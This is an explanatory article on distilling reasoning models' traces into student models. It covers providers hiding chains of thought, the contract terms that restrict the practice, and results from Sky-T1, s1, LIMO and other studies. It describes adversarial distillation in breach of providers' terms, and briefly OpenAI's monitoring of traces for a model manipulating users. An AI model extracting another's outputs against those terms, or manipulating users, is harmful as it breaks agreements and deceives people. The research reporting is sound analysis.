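# Distillation of reasoning traces as a way around secret training methods

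## What developers keep secret about reasoning models, and what a trace shows

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The text of those steps is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Several companies that sell access to such models withhold both their training methods and the traces. The two secrets are connected because a rival that collects enough traces can train its own model on them, and may gain much of the same ability without finding out how the first developer produced it.

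Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, classes this as authorised use, along with training on openly licensed models. It distinguishes both from "adversarial distillation", in which someone with access only to a model's outputs trains on them, often in breach of the provider's terms.

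### The trace, the summary and the answer

Take a small sum: what is the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462? The answer is 21. A trace for it might run like this (the example is invented):

> Both digit sums are divisible by 3, so 3 is a common factor. Dividing by it leaves 357 and 154. The digits of 154 add up to 10, so 3 doesn't divide both again. Hunting for factors could take a while, so I'll use Euclid's method instead: divide, keep the remainder, repeat. 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147. 462 = 3 × 147 + 21. 147 = 7 × 21 + 0. The greatest common factor is therefore 21. To check, 1071 / 21 = 51 and 462 / 21 = 22, and those share no factor.

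A reasoning summary is a short account of the trace, which the provider shows instead of the trace itself. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* uses the same sum, and its summary gives only the name of the algorithm, the three divisions and the result. A summary like this leaves out the abandoned search for factors, the decision to change approach and the check at the end. The loss is trivial on a sum this easy, but a summary can leave out far more on a hard problem. According to OpenAI's developer guide to reasoning models, traces range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

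### Two ways to train a reasoning model

Both routes start with a base model, which a developer has already trained to predict the next token in a very large body of text. They differ in where the examples of good reasoning come from.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems with a known result or coding tasks with tests.

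1. The model receives a problem and writes several attempts, each with its own trace and answer.
2. A checking program compares each answer with the known one (here, 21) and assigns a reward, say 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the text of rewarded attempts becomes more probable and the text of the others less so.
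4. The developer moves on to the next batch of problems, and repeats the process many times.

In the plain version, nobody writes out an example solution, and the checker does not evaluate the trace. Whatever habits lead to correct answers become more common. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the reasoning model o1, OpenAI reports that at this stage o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and switch approach when the current one fails. The expertise lies in choosing the problems and their difficulty, what exactly earns a reward, and the algorithm and schedule for adjusting the model. A developer that withholds those choices is practising method secrecy.

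Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's traces skips the loop. The rival sends questions to the teacher, stores each trace with its answer, perhaps throws out the ones that end wrongly, and trains the student to predict the stored text token by token. For one example the training minimises the next-token loss

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ ; θ)

where x is the question, y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's trace and answer in order, θ stands for the student's parameters, Σₜ is a sum over all those tokens, and p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's token yₜ after reading the question and the teacher's earlier tokens. With natural logarithms, a token to which the student gives probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gives 0.9 adds 0.11.

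The formula contains no reward, checker or schedule of problems, so the rival needs only the text y from the teacher. Researchers disagree about whether the trace accurately records the computation that led to the teacher's answer, but the student learns from the words either way.

Copied traces can also train a model on problems it never solves itself. Reinforcement learning stalls on such problems because every attempt scores zero, so no attempt can be reinforced over another. A teacher's trace already contains a worked solution, and it provides a training signal at every token, while a simple reward gives one number for the whole attempt. But the average loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so imitation alone moves the student towards the teacher and does little to make it better than the teacher. Discarding wrong traces reduces this limitation somewhat.

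### OpenAI's decision of September 2024

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and released an early version, o1-preview, the same day. The company disclosed that it had trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning to use its chain of thought, and that accuracy rose steadily with more computation, both in training and on each answer. It published no algorithm, training data or reward design. It published o1-preview's chain of thought for several difficult problems, so outsiders could see what a trace looked like, but users of the product would get a summary written by a model instead.

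OpenAI gave its reasons for hiding traces under the heading "Hiding the Chains of Thought". Its main argument was that if a trace is faithful and legible, the company can monitor it for warning signs, such as the model manipulating the user. That works only if the model can express its reasoning unaltered, so OpenAI would not train the traces to comply with its policies or to please users. It also did not want to show the public such unpolished text. OpenAI said it had weighed user experience, "competitive advantage", and the option of monitoring.

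The monitoring argument explains why OpenAI should leave the traces untrained, but not why it should hide them, since the company could monitor an untrained trace that customers can also read. The decision to hide them also depends on the wish to keep awkward text away from users and on the commercial motive. OpenAI did not rank these factors or say what the competitive advantage was. Preventing distillation is the obvious candidate, since a visible trace is ready-made training data, but that is an inference from the announcement.

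OpenAI conceded that hiding the trace had disadvantages, and said it tried to make up for them by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer. Some of the reasoning therefore still reaches the user. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, called it frustrating that customers pay for reasoning tokens they cannot see.

### What the providers show now, and what their terms forbid

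By autumn 2026 the three largest US providers had adopted much the same policy on showing reasoning. OpenAI does not return raw reasoning through its API, and it supplies a summary only on request. Google returns only the final output by default. According to its documentation, *Gemini thinking*, customers can turn on summaries, but they pay for the full reasoning even though they receive only the summary.

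Anthropic offers no setting that returns the raw chain of thought. Customers can instead get summaries written by a separate model, and on the newer Claude models they must request even these. The earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking output, while the Claude 4 models return a summary, according to AWS's page *Differences in thinking across model versions*.

A model that works through a long task over several calls needs its earlier reasoning back, so the provider can send the full reasoning to the customer's software in an encrypted block, which the software returns with the next call. Only the provider can decrypt the block. OpenAI's system removes these blocks when a customer moves a conversation to a different model family, a less capable model or another organisation, and OpenAI describes this as one of its "safeguards against distillation". Whatever weight competitive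 advantage carried in 2024, preventing distillation is now a stated purpose of at least part of the design.

None of this applies to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Whoever runs the model sees every token it writes, and only the licence restricts training on that text.

Developers of closed models also restrict the use of output by contract. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) give the user ownership of the output but forbid the user to "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". They also prohibit extracting output by automated means and attempting to reverse engineer the models. The 2025 version of OpenAI's separate agreement for business customers contains the same ban, subject to a "Permitted Exception". Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* likewise let the customer own the outputs but prohibit using the service to build a competing product,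 "including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic approves.

These clauses cover answers and summaries as well as traces, which matters because ordinary customers receive only answers and summaries. The clauses have the same force as any other contract. Anthropic can suspend a customer it reasonably believes has breached them, but it has to notice the breach first, and a rival that gets the text from someone else may never have agreed to the terms.

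### Capability, method and three questions

A capability is something a model can do, and researchers usually measure it by the share of a problem set that the model solves. The method is how the developer produced that capability. In the example above, a student trained on many traces like the one shown might learn to find common divisors reliably. But the student's developer could not learn from those traces how many problems the teacher had trained on, what had earned a reward, or how the algorithm had used the reward. The claim that distillation gets around secrecy about methods can therefore mean three things, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

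Reasoning traces replace the secret training method if a rival can use them, without doing any reinforcement learning itself, to train a student that comes close to the teacher on problems neither model has seen. The comparison has to include the student's score before fine-tuning, because the student may already have had some of the ability. It also has to cover more than one kind of problem, because a student that matches its teacher at competition mathematics may fall well short of it elsewhere.

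A rival that wants to repeat a model's training can see the results of that training in its traces, such as a tendency to backtrack and check. An experienced researcher may guess from these what sort of process was used. The Frontier Model Forum warns that attackers who have a model critique sample reasoning can in effect reverse-engineer its approach to solving problems. But knowing that approach doesn't establish how the model was trained, because many different training recipes could lead to similar text. Developers also sometimes publish their methods, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did for its R1 model.

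Traces could give a rival a head start on its own reinforcement learning. A student fine-tuned on them may solve some problems that the base model never solved, so more of its attempts earn a reward and the training has more to work with. The rival would still need a working reinforcement learning method, but it wouldn't have to be the one used to train the teacher. This probably matters most to a developer at the frontier, because further training could take the student past the teacher's level. To test whether traces help in this way, researchers have to run the same reinforcement learning with and without them, then compare the final performance and cost of each run.

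### The tests behind the numbers

Most of the experiments report scores on a few public benchmarks.

- **AIME**, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong US high-school students, in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.
- **MATH500** is a set of 500 problems from MATH, a larger collection of competition mathematics.
- **GPQA Diamond** has 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, with four options each, so that guessing scores about 25%.
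- **JEEBench** draws on the entrance examination for the Indian Institutes of Technology, in mathematics, physics and chemistry.
- **LiveCodeBench** collects dated problems from programming contests, which lets testers pick ones published after a model's training data ends.

Benchmark scores are comparable only if they come from the same testing procedure, because the procedure can change a score as much as the model does. On the 2024 AIME, OpenAI reported 74% for o1 with one attempt per problem, 83% with the most common answer among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts.

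AIME is also very small. Each year has two papers of 15 questions, so each of the 30 questions is worth 3.3 percentage points. If we treat the questions as a random draw from a larger pool, the score of a model that can solve half of that pool has a standard error of about 9 points on a single year's test. Averaging over repeated attempts reduces the variation between runs, but not the error that comes from testing on only those 30 questions. A student that scores one or two questions above or below its teacher may therefore be no different in ability.

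## Fine-tuning on small sets of reasoning traces

In January 2025, less than five months after OpenAI announced o1, three teams reported that supervised fine-tuning on another model's traces could make an ordinary language model a strong reasoner. A UC Berkeley team called NovaSky used about 17,000 examples, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere used 1,000, and DeepSeek used 800,000. All three teams used traces they could read in full, not hidden ones. Their results bear on whether a rival can match a model's reasoning ability without knowing its training method.

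### What $450 paid for

NovaSky's *Sky-T1* came first. NovaSky fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on reasoning traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. The student model, also from the Qwen team, had 32 billion parameters and could follow instructions, but had no special training in long reasoning.

NovaSky gave QwQ mathematics and programming problems and discarded every response that did not match the known answer or failed the problem's tests. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then rewrote the remaining traces in a uniform format. The final set had about 10,000 mathematics examples, 5,000 coding examples, and 1,000 science and puzzle examples.

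By NovaSky's own measurements, fine-tuning closed most of the gap between the student and its teacher. The student's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 16.7% to 43.3%, or from 5 questions to 13, while the teacher solved 15. Its score also rose from 76.2% to 82.4% on MATH500 (teacher 85.4%), from 40.8% to 56.8% on the medium problems of LiveCodeBench (teacher 56.3%), and from 45.5% to 56.8% on GPQA Diamond (teacher 52.5%).

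NovaSky advertised a way to "train your own O1 preview model within $450". The student model scored slightly higher than o1-preview on MATH500, AIME and the harder coding problems. But o1-preview scored 75.2% on GPQA Diamond, 18 points above the student, so the comparison holds for mathematics and coding but not for science.

The $450 figure is correct for the training run alone, which took 19 hours on eight H100 processors, or 152 processor-hours. NovaSky priced these at about $3 an hour, based on the cloud provider Lambda's rate. The figure excludes the cost of generating QwQ's responses, including the discarded ones, the rewriting by GPT-4o-mini, and the earlier experiments. In one of those experiments, 3,000 to 4,000 mathematics problems were enough to reach 43.3% on AIME. Adding coding examples then lowered the score to 36.7%, and NovaSky had to add harder problems of both kinds to restore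 it. The larger set improved coding but brought no gain on AIME over the first few thousand examples.

Smaller students did much worse. NovaSky saw only modest improvements in models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, which often produced repetitive text. One 14-billion-parameter coding model rose from 42.6% to 46.3% on LiveCodeBench.

### From 59,000 questions to 1,000

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest method that would still produce a strong reasoning model. They collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources. Just over half came from NuminaMath, a large collection of online mathematics problems, and the rest included old AIME papers, science olympiads, law-school admission tests and 182 probability questions from Stanford's doctoral examinations. They sent every question to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental, whose API at the time returned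 the reasoning trace along with the answer, and stored both. They then narrowed the pool in three stages.

1. **Quality.** Removing questions that had caused API errors left 54,116, and removing badly formatted ones left 51,581. From these the team picked 384 directly, from sources that it trusted.
2. **Difficulty.** Two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, attempted every question, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded them. The team dropped any question that either model solved, which left 24,496.
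3. **Diversity.** Claude sorted the questions by subject. The team then repeatedly chose a subject at random and drew one question from it, strongly favouring those with long traces, until it had 1,000 questions across 50 subjects.

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the larger of the two models in the second stage, was also the student. Apart from the 384 early picks, the student therefore trained only on questions it had already failed. By the team's own grading, only 53.6% of the teacher's 1,000 answers were correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning.

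Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 7 processor-hours, which would cost roughly $20 at NovaSky's price. But selecting the 1,000 training examples depended on the length of each trace, so the team first needed traces for the whole pool. A rival that copied this procedure would have to make about 59,000 queries.

To test whether the selection mattered, the team trained the same student on other sets and capped thinking at about 30,000 tokens in every test. The chosen 1,000 examples gave 50.0% on AIME 2024, 93.0% on MATH500 and 57.6% on GPQA Diamond. A random 1,000 gave 36.7%, 90.6% and 52.0% on the same tests. A set spread evenly over subjects, without regard to difficulty, gave 26.7% on AIME, the same as the student's score before fine-tuning. The 1,000 examples with the longest traces gave slightly better results than the chosen set on GPQA Diamond (59.6%) and worse results on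 MATH500 (90.4%). On AIME, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between those two sets ran from 36.7 points worse for the longest traces to no difference.

Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 processor-hours, more than 50 times as much, and produced scores of 53.3%, 92.8% and 58.1%. None of these differs measurably from the corresponding score with 1,000 examples. On AIME, the interval for the difference runs from 13 points worse than the small set to 20 points better.

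Selecting the traces seems to matter most on the hardest test. On MATH500, an easier one, the student scored 84.0% before fine-tuning. Training on 1,000 random traces raised that score by 6.6 points, compared with 9 points for the chosen set.

### How much came from budget forcing

The best-known s1 scores also rely on budget forcing, which changes how the finished model runs and involves no further training. If the model reasons for too long, the software inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model has to answer. If the model is about to stop too soon, the software blocks that marker and adds "Wait", and the model continues reasoning. In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and is about to stop, but after "Wait" is added, it rereads the word and counts three.

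| | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| After fine-tuning on 1,000 traces | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| With budget forcing as well | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

Fine-tuning accounts for seven of the nine extra AIME questions, 43 of the 45 extra problems on MATH500, and 15 of the 21 extra questions on GPQA Diamond. Budget forcing adds the rest, but this seems to overstate its effect, because the bottom row of the table appears to combine the best setting for each test. In the paper's breakdown, the model reaches 56.7% on AIME only when the software adds "Wait" four times, and at that setting it scores 92.2% on MATH500 and 58.6% on GPQA Diamond.

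Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found that the reported rise in accuracy with thinking time comes largely from cutting the model off early. This lowers its score at short lengths, so a plot of score against length slopes upwards even if extra thinking adds little. Budget forcing also requires nothing from the teacher, so 50.0%, the score without it, is the better figure for judging distillation.

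This also changes the comparison with o1-preview. The lead of up to 27% on competition mathematics claimed in the paper's abstract is relative. The model scored 56.7% and o1-preview scored 44.6%, a difference of 12 points. Without budget forcing, the lead is about 5 points, or fewer than two questions. On GPQA Diamond, o1-preview was well ahead, at 73.3%.

Gemini, the teacher, solved 18 of the 30 AIME questions, and its student s1 solved 15, or 17 with budget forcing. The team could compare them only on AIME. An API error kept blocking Gemini's output, so the researchers entered the AIME questions into its web interface by hand and skipped the two longer tests.

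### The same questions with new traces

A week after releasing s1, the team released s1.1. The new model was trained on the same 1,000 questions with the same procedure, but Gemini's traces were replaced with ones from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that scored 79.8% on AIME 2024. Comparing the two models therefore comes close to a controlled test of the teacher's effect. The project's model card on Hugging Face lists both students at 56.7% on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025 I, the first of that year's two papers, it lists s1 at 26.7% and s1.1 at 60.0%. All four scores use budget forcing.

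The score of 56.7% is 17 out of 30 questions, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 73% (calculated by the Wilson method, which suits small samples). On the 2025 paper, s1 solved 4 of 15 questions (11% to 52%) and s1.1 solved 9 of 15 (36% to 80%). These last two intervals overlap widely, so the increase of 33 points is not decisive.

Both models answered the same questions, so overlapping intervals don't settle whether one is better. A fairer test counts only the questions that one model solved and the other missed. The published scores don't identify these questions, but in the case most favourable to s1.1, it solved everything that s1 solved, plus five more. If the two models were equally good and differed on five questions, the same model would solve all five about 6% of the time. The evidence would be weaker if s1 solved any questions that s1.1 missed.

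By the same reasoning, a gap of five questions or fewer never reaches the usual 5% threshold, whichever questions each model got right. A significant difference therefore requires a gap of at least 40 points on a single AIME paper, or 20 points on a full year. Budget forcing gained s1 only two questions, far too few to be significant. Fine-tuning gained it seven, which can be significant depending on how the individual questions fell, and the 43 extra problems it solved on MATH500 put the benefit of fine-tuning beyond reasonable doubt.

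Muennighoff and colleagues later published combined scores for both 2025 exam papers, which showed a smaller gap. With budget forcing, s1 solved 11 of the 30 questions and s1.1 solved 15. If the model card describes the same runs, s1 must have done slightly better than s1.1 on the second paper, by 7 questions to 6. Without budget forcing, the combined scores were 8 and 15. On the other tests, s1.1 was ahead by 2.4 points on MATH500 and 4 points on GPQA Diamond, differences that chance could also produce. R1 was probably the better teacher, since s1, which was trained on Gemini's traces, did not lead on any of the tests overall, but the difference between 26.7% and 60.0% greatly exaggerates R1's advantage.

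The team also found that scores could vary noticeably between runs even when the random seed stayed the same and the model always chose its most probable token. Tiny numerical differences in the software's calculations, such as those caused by a change in batch size, could alter one token thousands of tokens into a trace and lead to a different answer.

### What 800,000 examples bought

DeepSeek had the least to overcome because it distilled its own model. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) describes R1's training and says it also distilled several smaller models from R1 and released them. According to a later reconstruction in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, such as writing tasks. It also tried reinforcement learning directly on a 32-billion-parameter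 model but got a lower score than with distillation.

s1.1 learned from the same teacher, so its scores allow a comparison between training on 1,000 examples and training on 800,000. The figures below come from the s1 paper, and those for s1.1 are without budget forcing.

| Model | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | – | 79.8% | 70.0% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
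| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 800,000 | 57.1% | 56.3% | 94.5% | 65.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 800,000 | 58.3% | 49.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 800,000 | 61.7% | 48.0% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| s1.1-32B | 1,000 | 56.7% | 50.0% | 94.4% | 60.6% |

At 32 billion parameters, the two students score almost the same on all four tests. But DeepSeek reported 72.6% on AIME 2024 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, 14 points higher than the figure in the table, and by that figure the student trained on the larger set is clearly better. The s1 paper used DeepSeek's figure in its main comparison and the lower one in its appendix. The most likely reason for the discrepancy is a difference in testing procedures.

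None of the students matches R1, which is a far larger model. DeepSeek reports that the 32-billion-parameter student scored only 7 points below R1 on AIME 2024. The gap is 20 points on the 2025 AIME exams, which appeared after DeepSeek had released the models, and 9 points on GPQA Diamond. The students acquired a large part of R1's ability, but a rival that judged them by AIME 2024 alone would overestimate how much.

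### Smaller students need more examples

OpenThoughts, a project to build open training sets for reasoning models, provides the longest series of results for a small student. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports four generations of models with 7 billion parameters. The first came from Bespoke Labs, which had fine-tuned students on about 17,000 traces from R1.

| Model | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (2023–24) |
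|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | none | 15.0% | 8.0% | 24.6% | 36.2% |
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 14.3% | 12.7% | 31.8% | 27.4% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 29.3% | 25.3% | 44.1% | 38.8% |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 1 million | 60.7% | 38.7% | 47.0% | 56.3% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 69.0% | 53.3% | 53.7% | 64.5% |

In early 2025, 17,000 reasoning traces were enough to train a student of 32 billion parameters but too few for one of 7 billion. The smaller model gained nothing on AIME 2024 and got worse at coding, while the larger model, which Bespoke Labs trained on the same traces, scored 63.3% on AIME 2024. According to the review *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), Bespoke Labs reported improvements at both sizes on its own tests. Part of the smaller model's failure may therefore come from the testing, although the result is consistent with NovaSky's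 experience.

The later rows don't isolate the effect of quantity, because the project also changed the questions and the teacher. Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 smaller experiments, most of them with 31,600 examples, to find out which choices mattered. They could enlarge a set at least sixteenfold by asking the teacher for several answers to each question, and students trained on the larger sets were markedly better. Removing wrong answers didn't help significantly. For the final set they used QwQ-32B, which was a better teacher than R1 although it scored lower on the tests.

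A rival therefore doesn't need access to the strongest model, or even a way to check its answers. OpenThinker3-7B beat DeepSeek's own distilled model of the same size by 15 points on AIME 2025 and by 20 on GPQA Diamond, though the two started from different versions of Qwen. But on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts, the student's score fell from 12.7% before fine-tuning to 10.2% after it.

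### Repeating old examples or adding new ones

The most detailed scaling study of 2026, *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026), found that small sets work better than large ones, provided that the student sees them many times. It fixed training at 51,200 updates, with one example per update. These could cover 51,200 different traces seen once, 3,200 seen 16 times, or 400 seen 128 times. The students were three base models, Olmo3-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, tested on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA.

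Olmo3-7B averaged 17.2% after one pass through the 51,200 traces, 38.5% after 16 passes through 3,200, and 38.4% after 128 passes through 400. Repetition helped until the student had almost memorised the examples, that is, until its most probable next token nearly always matched the teacher's. Further repetition had no effect on Olmo3-7B and harmed the Qwen models. Qwen3-4B peaked at 29.1% after 8 passes and had dropped to 12.4% by 128.

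Part of the contrast comes from a weak baseline. After one pass through the large set, Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its answers within the 30,000-token limit and scored 11.5% on GPQA, well below the 25% that guessing would give. After 32 passes through a smaller set, it finished about 89%. Much of the benefit of repetition was that the student learned to stop and answer. Because of the cap on updates, the team never made several passes through all 51,200 traces, as a well-funded rival presumably would.

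With the number of passes held constant, more examples did help when the teacher was good. Kopiczko and colleagues also trained Olmo3-7B, in runs of 16 passes, on mathematics traces from two Qwen3 teachers, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion. Going from 400 traces to 1,600 raised the student's average from 26.1% to 35.5% with the larger teacher, but only from 20.6% to 20.8% with the smaller one. A student trained only on traces that ended in a wrong answer again did about as well as one trained only on correct traces.

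Other work from 2026 finds that returns diminish at very different points. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), increasing the training set from 16,500 to 88,900 examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's score across five benchmarks from 71.8% to 79.7%, but the last two increases in size added only 0.3 and 0.4 points. DeepSeek-Math-7B, which already specialised in mathematics, gained just 2.7 points over the same range. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the structure and quality of reasoning examples matter more than their number, and that extra examples sometimes hurt performance.

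Chemistry is an exception. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) reports that a student's score on the chemistry tasks it trained on kept rising from 19.3 to 32.5 as the training set grew from 50,000 to 360,000 examples. Its scores on other chemistry tasks hardly changed. Specialised knowledge may take more examples to pass on than a general habit of working through a problem.

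A small set can still suffice in 2026, but for a narrower purpose than the headlines of 2025 implied. A few hundred to a few thousand traces can give a capable student most of the available gain on competition mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that such a student had already learned much of this ability in pretraining. A rival that wants a small model, or skill in a specialised field, will probably need tens or hundreds of thousands of traces.

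### The teachers all showed their reasoning

QwQ and R1 are open-weight models, and Google's API still returned Gemini's traces at the time. The s1 team also tried Claude 3.7, whose full thinking was visible to customers too. They found it a worse teacher than R1 but did not publish the scores. No student was trained on traces from OpenAI's o1 models, whose scores served only as targets to beat.

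Of the three developers, only DeepSeek had also published its method. Alibaba's Qwen team had not disclosed how it trained QwQ-32B-Preview, nor had Google disclosed the technical details of its Gemini model. The Sky-T1 and s1 teams therefore got around this secrecy by obtaining much of their teacher models' measured ability in mathematics without learning how Alibaba or Google had produced it.

Google has since closed the route that s1 took, because its API now returns summaries at most.

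## What the student learns and what it already had

s1's student solved 8 AIME questions before fine-tuning on 1,000 traces and 15 afterward. The traces may have taught it how to solve the additional seven (transfer), or pretraining may have already given it most of the skill and the traces only got it to use that skill (elicitation). The difference matters to a developer that hides its traces, because each leaked trace gives a rival some ability it lacked if the gain comes from transfer, whereas with elicitation the rival takes less from the teacher but also needs fewer traces.

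Transfer and elicitation predict different results when researchers change the student, the subject or the traces. Under transfer, a student with poor mathematical pretraining should gain about as much as a well-prepared one, but under elicitation it should gain very little. In subjects the traces don't cover, transfer predicts little improvement, while elicitation predicts improvement wherever the student knows the subject but was failing to work through the problems. Mistakes in the traces should make a student worse if it learns its mathematics from them, but should hardly affect one that only needs a pattern to follow. Both processes can operate in the same student, so the experiments provide evidence about how much each contributes.

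### Why imitation failed in 2023

The best-known sceptical result predates reasoning models. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's replies, mostly from conversations users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's replies as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter student's score fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. More imitation data didn't help, but a larger base model did.

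The students had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did too 13% of the time before fine-tuning and 81% of the time after. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model's abilities come mainly from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly helps it use knowledge it already has. LLaMA lacked ChatGPT's knowledge, so it learned to imitate how correct answers sound. Narrow imitation worked much better. The same student scored 27% on Natural Questions after training on 6,000 questions and answers written to resemble that benchmark.

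By 2025 the students had far better pretraining, and the new tests were mostly mathematics, which requires less factual recall. The training text had also changed from chat replies to reasoning traces, and copying the style of a trace can change how a student reaches its answer. Copying ChatGPT's confident tone doesn't do this, but a student that copies the habit of checking a result writes out a check, and everything it writes afterwards can depend on what the check found.

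In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, the academic paper behind Sky-T1, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the text by training the same student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on two kinds of examples. Training on about 4,600 long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview raised its score from 84.8% to 89.2% on MATH500 and from 16.7% to 40.0% on AIME 2024. Training on conventional short solutions instead lowered the scores to 70.4% and 13.3%. A good base model was therefore not enough by itself, because the gain depended on the kind of example.

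### 817 examples and a better base model

*LIMO* (Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested the other half of the explanation, the base model. It trained the same student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on only 817 mathematics problems with carefully selected solutions. The student's score rose from 16.5% to 57.1% on AIME 2024 and from 79.4% to 94.8% on MATH500. Ye and colleagues propose that once pretraining has covered a subject thoroughly, a few good examples can serve as "cognitive templates" that show the model how to use its knowledge.

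They then trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same examples. This older model has the same architecture and number of parameters, but its pretraining data was poorer, particularly in mathematics and code. After training, it scored 10.0% on AIME 2024, which is lower than Qwen2.5's score before any fine-tuning. It therefore gained at most 10 points, while Qwen2.5 gained 41. This difference is hard to explain by transfer alone, because both students were trained on the same solutions.

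The quality of the solutions still mattered. Ye and colleagues sorted solutions to 500 of the problems into five grades. Solutions in the top grade explained and checked each step, while those in the bottom grade only listed the steps. Training on the top grade instead of the bottom raised scores by about 15 points on AIME and 12 on MATH500. This is compatible with elicitation only if elicitation requires a good template.

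Li, Cao and colleagues measured more directly what students could do beforehand. They gave each student many attempts at the problems in OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad questions, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. After fine-tuning on 17,000 R1 traces, the students solved about as many problems in one attempt as they had previously solved in 2 to 16. Students that gained little from repeated attempts also gained little from the traces. For example, Llama-3.1-8B scored under 10% with eight attempts, and fine-tuning barely improved it.

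So the student could already answer many of these problems correctly, but not reliably. Reliability matters a lot in practice, since a user who doesn't know the answer can't pick out the one correct attempt in sixteen. Still, a student that becomes more reliable has learned less from its teacher than one that becomes able to solve the problem at all.

Low-rank adaptation trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. It trained the students about as well as full fine-tuning did, while updating fewer than 5% of the parameters. Earlier research had found the method poor at teaching new knowledge, so Li, Cao and colleagues suggest that the students were mainly learning a pattern of reasoning.

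### Training on damaged traces

The same team damaged the 4,600 QwQ traces in various ways and trained a fresh copy of the student on each version. The average in the table covers MATH500, AIME 2024, OlympiadBench and the 2023 AMC, an easier contest than AIME.

| Traces used for training | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 84.8% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Correct and unaltered | 89.2% | 40.0% | 66.3% |
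| *Changes to content* | | | |
| Wrong final answers | 88.6% | 30.0% | 63.1% |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 86.6% | 33.3% | 63.0% |
| 50% of digits randomised | 87.6% | 36.7% | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits randomised | 85.6% | 30.0% | 62.0% |
| All digits randomised | 5.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| *Changes to structure* | | | |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 82.0% | 26.7% | 57.2% |
| All steps shuffled | 81.8% | 23.3% | 56.1% |
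| All steps deleted, final solution kept | 79.2% | 13.3% | 49.5% |
| All steps swapped for steps from other traces | 77.0% | 10.0% | 44.5% |

Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the structure of a reasoning trace matters but the content of its individual steps hardly does. Their evidence on structure is good. Students trained on shuffled steps still wrote long answers full of reasoning words, but over 92% of those answers opened with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", when there was nothing yet to reconsider. Length and reasoning words therefore don't produce the gain by themselves.

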